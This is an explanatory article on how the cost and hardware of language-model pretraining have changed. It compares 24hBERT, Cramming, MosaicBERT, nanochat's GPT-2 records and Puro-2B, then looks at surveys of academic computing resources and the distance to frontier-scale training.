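The 24hBERT averages for the two smaller cards are less reliable than they look, because some fine-tuning runs failed to produce a valid number and the averages leave those tasks out. On the A4000, only MNLI, MRPC and CoLA remain, and the rise from 49.9 to 58.3 comes almost entirely from CoLA, which went from 0 to 32.9. On the tasks for which both recipes have 2023 scores, 24hBERT averages 69.7 against the other recipe's 76.4 on the 2080 Ti, and 58.3 against 75.7 on the A4000. Only the A6000 has a full set of results, where 24hBERT is 6.8 points behind.

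Geiping and Goldstein mainly blame the size of the model. A network as large as BERT-large runs slowly on a single small card, and the 2080 Ti processed only 1.2 billion tokens in a day, a tenth of what 24hBERT processed on eight cards. With batches of 4,096 sequences, that is about 2,300 updates instead of 23,000. Their own, smaller model processed 4.3 billion tokens on the same card.

They also tested the recipe's model and training settings separately on the A4000, using BERT's original text sources. Their own model with their own training settings reached 81.8 percent on MNLI. Substituting only 24hBERT's large model lowered this to 76.8 percent, and substituting only its training settings lowered it to 79.9 percent. Neither change alone explains the 58.9 percent that the complete recipe scored on that card, and the combination seems to have been unstable.

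These results don't contradict those of Izsak and colleagues, whose recipe was for a server with seven to seventeen times as much computing power. Princeton's replication used hardware much closer to the original and got scores close to the published ones. *Cramming* does show that the recipe's choices, above all the choice of a large model, depend on how much computing power is available.

### What worked on the smaller budget

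Models of different shapes had similar losses at the end of the day and similar MNLI scores. A four-layer model processed about 161,000 tokens a second and scored 79.1, while a 24-layer model processed about 30,000 and scored 80.8. A 12-layer model scored slightly higher, at 81.7. The pattern has limits, since 24hBERT's large model did worse in the separate test and a tiny model that processed a million tokens a second scored only 56.1.

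Geiping and Goldstein therefore looked for changes that made each update faster without making the model much smaller. They removed the bias terms, small constants that most layers add to their output, and settled on a 16-layer network otherwise close to BERT-base. They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting. Their one-day run never repeats any text, so overfitting isn't a concern.

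They followed 24hBERT in bringing the learning rate to zero as the time ran out, but used a longer warmup and a faster decay. The batch started small and grew to 8,192 sequences over the first 60 percent of training. In the 2023 version they masked 25 percent of the tokens, mostly because that number suited the hardware, and found no further gain at 40 percent. This fits the Princeton results, where a model of about this size did best at 20 percent.

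Better training text helped about as much as either the architecture changes or the training changes. Geiping and Goldstein replaced Wikipedia and BookCorpus with part of The Pile, a large public collection of text. They discarded passages that the tokenizer could not compress well, such as leftover web page code, and put sequences with short sentences first. On the A6000, going back to the original text lowered the average score from 80.4 to 78.6. Undoing most of the training changes lowered it to 78.0, and undoing most of the architecture changes lowered it to 78.3. 24hBERT used BERT's original text, so better text might have improved its results too.

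By 2023, the best model trained in one day on a single GPU was nearly as good as BERT-base. It scored 84.0 on the matched MNLI set, against BERT-base's 83.3, and the two models' GLUE averages without CoLA were both 84.0. On CoLA it scored 51.8, about five points lower than BERT-base. Its average on a selection of tasks from the harder SuperGLUE benchmark was also lower, at 54.2 against 56.6.

The strict fine-tuning rules also affect the absolute scores here. BERT-base scored 58.8 on RTE in these tests, whereas Liao and colleagues quote a development score of 71.1 for it from another paper. This 12-point gap for nominally the same model is larger than nearly all the differences between recipes, so scores from separate papers are a poor basis for ranking recipes.

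It is unclear why CoLA lagged. Geiping and Goldstein suggest that the shared fine-tuning settings may suit it badly, or that the model needs to read more text before it can judge grammar well. Their 2022 experiments give little support to the second idea. They trained for two days on eight A6000s, using 16 times the computation of their one-day run on a single A6000, and MNLI accuracy rose from 83.9 to 86.5. The CoLA score fell from 44.5 to 42.9, though it rose to 46.6 in a variant with no limit on gradient size.

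## What training costs now, and who can afford it

*MosaicBERT* (Portes, Trott and colleagues, 2023) reported training a BERT-style model in 1.13 hours on eight A100s for about $20, with an average score of 79.6 on GLUE's development sets. Training larger models that generate text has also become cheaper, though part of each drop in price depends on what the price includes.

### A BERT for $20

The $20 model was slightly weaker than BERT-base, which scored about 81 in Geiping and Goldstein's tests. MosaicBERT reached 82.2 after 2.81 hours, or about $50 at the same hourly rate. Liao and colleagues' re-implementation of 24hBERT averaged 84.3 on the development sets, while MosaicBERT's base model scored 83.4 after 5.27 hours, so MosaicBERT is not a cheaper equivalent of 24hBERT. Even this comparison is rough, because the models were fine-tuned differently.

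A fairer comparison is with the ordinary BERT-base that Portes and colleagues trained on the same web text, with the same batch size and hardware. It took 11.5 hours to reach 83.2, and MosaicBERT took 4.6. The main changes were:

- FlashAttention, which computes attention with fewer transfers between the GPU's large, slow memory and its small, fast memory.
- ALiBi, which replaces learned positions with a penalty on attention that grows with the distance between two tokens. A model trained on 128 tokens can then handle 256 with little loss, so this would also have eased 24hBERT's length limit.
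- Gated linear units, which add a matrix to each layer to control how much of each value passes through. They slow down every update and add 27 million parameters, but they raise accuracy.
- Layer normalisation in 16-bit arithmetic, and code that removes padding instead of processing it.

The team also masked 30 percent of the tokens instead of 15, which raised accuracy slightly without taking more time, much as one would expect from the Princeton masking study.

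MosaicBERT's results also suggest that a base-size model might have served Izsak and colleagues at least as well as the large one they chose for 24hBERT. Portes and colleagues trained a base and a large version of MosaicBERT on about two passes through their text, and the large one overtook the base one only after about 25 hours, or 200 GPU-hours. The 24hBERT recipe needs roughly 70 GPU-hours on 40 GB A100s. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the base model finished its run at 25 hours, when the large one was only about a third of the way through, and Kaddour and colleagues warned against comparing runs at different points in their schedules.

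### GPT-2, from $43,000 to $40

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a left-to-right model with 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, puts the cost at about $43,000 (32 TPU chips × 168 hours × $8 an hour) in nanochat's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026). His open-source training program, nanochat, matched GPT-2 in January 2026 after 3.04 hours on eight H100s, the data-centre card that followed the A100. That run cost $73, at $24 an hour for the server. The cost had fallen by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or 2.5 each year.

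"Matched" here means beating GPT-2's score on CORE, an average over 22 language and knowledge tests. nanochat's *Leaderboard* records how the time fell after that:

| Date in 2026 | Hours | Cost at $24 an hour | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | $73 | First record |
| 2 February | 2.91 | $70 | 8-bit arithmetic in most layers |
| 5 February | 2.76 | $66 | Batch doubled to about a million tokens |
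| 3 March | 2.02 | $48 | Different training text |
| 9 March | 1.80 | $43 | Changes found by an AI agent |
| 14 March | 1.65 | $40 | Further changes found by an AI agent |

RepoPilot, a site that summarises code repositories, lists the 14 March run as the latest entry in a copy from June 2026. According to Apidog's *train your own chatgpt*, the agent tested ideas on a 12-layer model that trains in about five minutes, then applied the successful ones to the full 24-layer model.

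The largest single gain came from switching to NVIDIA's ClimbMix dataset, which cut the training time by 27 percent. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success. The record is less exact than it looks, because the 3 March version qualified on its average score over seven runs, three of which fell short of GPT-2's score.

Karpathy credits the overall fall in price to better hardware, software, algorithms and data, but doesn't say how much each contributed. A note by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, allows a rough estimate. It cites two analyses of a smaller GPT-2, which both found that the arithmetic needed to match the original had fallen by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. That compounds to a factor of 27 to 41 over seven years. If the larger model improved at the same rate, cheaper and better-used hardware would account for the remaining factor of about 14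 to 22. However, the two analyses differ widely on the total gain, as one found a 707-fold speedup on fixed hardware and the other a 75-fold reduction in cost.

The first nanochat record used 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1.7 times the estimate for 24hBERT, and took an eighth of the time. At that speed, the same server would complete 24hBERT's computation in about an hour and three quarters for about $42, not far below the 2021 cost of $50 to $100. Renting newer GPUs has therefore reduced the time needed for a given amount of computation much more than the cost.

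In a public contest, entrants compete to train the smaller GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a set loss in the least time on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and March 2026 they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries, 3.0 to adaptations of existing ideas and 1.6 to inventions. Like 24hBERT, the fast versions get most of their speed from work that others had already published.

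In May 2026, three Yale students cut the record to 81.2 seconds as a class project (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*). An AI system from the company Recursive reached 77.34 seconds in June, according to a post on Backlist's *@ypwang61* page. At $24 an hour, a 77-second run costs about 50 cents.

### A two-billion-parameter model for $6,900

Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), most of them at Tsinghua University, trained a much larger model, *Puro-2B*, on RTX 5090s, which Nvidia sells to consumers. They trained the two-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens. It averages 57.8 over 15 tests of mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge. Two models of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, average 55.1 and 60.7.

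Training had two phases. In the first, 24 GPUs processed 439 billion tokens of mostly general English text in 10.4 days. In the second, 96 GPUs processed another 960 billion tokens, with more mathematics and code, in 7.2 days. To choose the text, the team briefly trained a small existing model on samples from each source and compared the results.

In the second phase, the team sorted the text from each source by quality, where scores were available, and put the best last. If they had followed the usual advice to lower the learning rate to zero, the model could hardly have changed by the time it was trained on the best text. They therefore stopped lowering the rate near the end and instead reduced noise by averaging the parameters of six late versions of the model.

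Luo and colleagues estimated the savings from each part of the method separately:

| Change | Estimated gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 cards | 2.77× | Peak speed per dollar of an H200, a data-centre card |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 1.34× | 16-bit arithmetic, after allowing for a small loss of quality |
| MuonH, a new update rule | 1.19× | Muon, the rule it builds on |
| Data order and averaging | 2.40× | The same text shuffled, with a falling learning rate |

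These gains can't be multiplied together, because each was measured against a different baseline. The team tested the arithmetic and the update rule on short runs of 20 tokens per parameter, while the final model was trained on about 700. The 2.40 figure is also an extrapolation from a fitted curve, on which matching Puro-2B with shuffled text would cost $16,550, more than twice the cost of the longest such run.

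The hardware figure is probably too generous. Luo and colleagues priced an H200 at the public rental rate of $4 an hour, but priced an RTX 5090 at $0.31 by spreading their own hardware and electricity costs over five years. A lab that bought H200s and kept them for five years would pay less than the rental rate. Nvidia's licence terms restrict public rental of the RTX 5090, though some private providers quoted prices close to $0.31. The team also modified Nvidia's drivers so that the RTX 5090s could exchange data directly, which Nvidia does not support, and could not publish all the details.

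At $0.31 an hour, the 22,514 GPU-hours come to about $6,900. This covers one run of the finished recipe, but not data preparation, trial and failed runs, evaluation, networking, storage or salaries. By the same accounting, reproducing SmolLM3-3B, a larger and stronger open model, would cost $719,000. The project still had help from an investment firm, Yanfu Investments, which provided GPUs that allowed it to expand from 24 to 96.

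Searching for a training recipe can cost far more than the run it improves, as it did for 24hBERT. Prime Intellect, a computing company, describes an extreme case in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). Its AI agents used about 14,000 H200-hours on some 10,000 runs to lower one record for training a small GPT-2 model from 2,990 updates to 2,930, a 2 percent improvement. At $4 an hour, that computing time would cost $56,000, although the company used idle machines.

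### What researchers have to work with

Many academic labs can't rent GPUs, even at a low price. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Most used machines their institutions owned, typically with one to eight GPUs available for days at a time. Owning often makes sense because a server with eight 80 GB A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, but about $650,000 to reserve on Amazon's cloud for five years. However, researchers using their institution's machines may have to queue, and one respondent said the wait could last two or three days.

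The same survey found that 17 percent of respondents pretrained models with fewer than a billion parameters, while 70 to 80 percent used GPUs for fine-tuning, running models or training small ones. Better software could widen the range of models that researchers can train. Khandelwal and colleagues measured the training speed of Pythia-1B, an open billion-parameter model, on four A100s and estimated that a full run would take 18 days with well-chosen settings, compared with 41 days with the defaults.

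The 24hBERT recipe takes about 18 hours on four A100s, which is well within the typical academic's reach. The fastest nanochat run would take about 13 hours on one H100, but only 10 percent of respondents had access to that card. Puro-2B would take about 117 days on eight RTX 5090s, assuming the same speed per card, so its low price still depends on having a cluster.

Published papers suggest that researchers' equipment has improved. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences. For each paper that gave enough detail, they multiplied the number of GPUs in its largest setup by the peak speed of each card. The median rose from 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, the combined peak of four A100s. The server that Izsak and colleagues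 used to train 24hBERT on an "academic budget" had a peak of about 1,000 trillion, which is about eleven times the 2020 median and slightly below the 2025 median.

Between 2020 and 2023, the best-equipped fifth of papers had 84 to 90 percent of the reported computing capability each year but received 27 to 32 percent of the citations. After adjusting for factors such as year and topic, Chen and colleagues found that papers with ten times the capability ranked about 3.5 percentage points higher in citations. Modest equipment doesn't prevent influential work, but citation counts leave out studies that researchers never attempted because they lacked the hardware, which are the more important loss for pretraining.

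Pretraining seems to need more GPUs than other research on large models. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied 5,889 conference papers from 2022 to 2024 on large general-purpose models. The median paper used four GPUs, but papers focused on pretraining reported significantly more than those on fine-tuning or on using finished models. Only 13 percent of the papers focused on pretraining.

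All three studies depend on what researchers choose to report. Khandelwal and colleagues recruited respondents through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so their 50 academics are not a random sample. Only 38.5 percent of the papers in Chen and colleagues' collection gave both the type and number of GPUs. The yearly share rose from about 15 percent in 2020 to 49 percent in 2025, so part of the rise in the median could be due to a change in who reports.

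Papers also often understate how many GPUs the work took. Hao and colleagues asked authors how many they had used and could compare 140 answers with the published papers. In 46 percent of cases the true number was higher, often because the paper left out some experiments. Peak speed is also an imperfect measure of resources because eight GPUs count the same whether a group has them for an afternoon or a year.

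### The distance to the largest models

In December 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The actual figures may be much lower. The 24hBERT run took about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, one four-millionth of that upper limit. One server repeating the run every day would need about 11,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

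Training Puro-2B took about 1.4 × 10²² operations, still some 7,000 times fewer than the ceiling and about 700 times fewer than the 10²⁵ at which the European Union's AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) discusses the AI Act threshold.

Falling prices won't close this gap by themselves, because large companies can use the same improvements. They are also adding computing capacity faster than prices are falling. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, the record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year, while the price of matching GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

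Small groups can still do useful research on pretraining without matching the largest models. Luo and colleagues, for instance, tested whether putting the best text last still helped after fine-tuning. They ran the second phase with and without this ordering, then gave both models the same further training in mathematics. The model trained on sorted text kept a lead of about two points on a test of school-level problems.

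Some results from cheap runs also hold at much larger scale. The Muon optimizer, which updates each weight matrix as a whole instead of scaling every parameter separately, first appeared in the small GPT-2 contest. Nanochat and Puro-2B use it or a variant, and so do Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two leading Chinese models of 2025.

Other results from small models don't carry over to larger ones. Karpathy found that a batch of half a million tokens, which suited his 12-layer model, was too small for a 26-layer one, and he advises checking every setting at the intended size. METR cites research which found that the largest gains in efficiency have come from ideas whose advantage grows with scale, such as the transformer. A lab that can afford only small runs may test such an idea, see little benefit and drop it.
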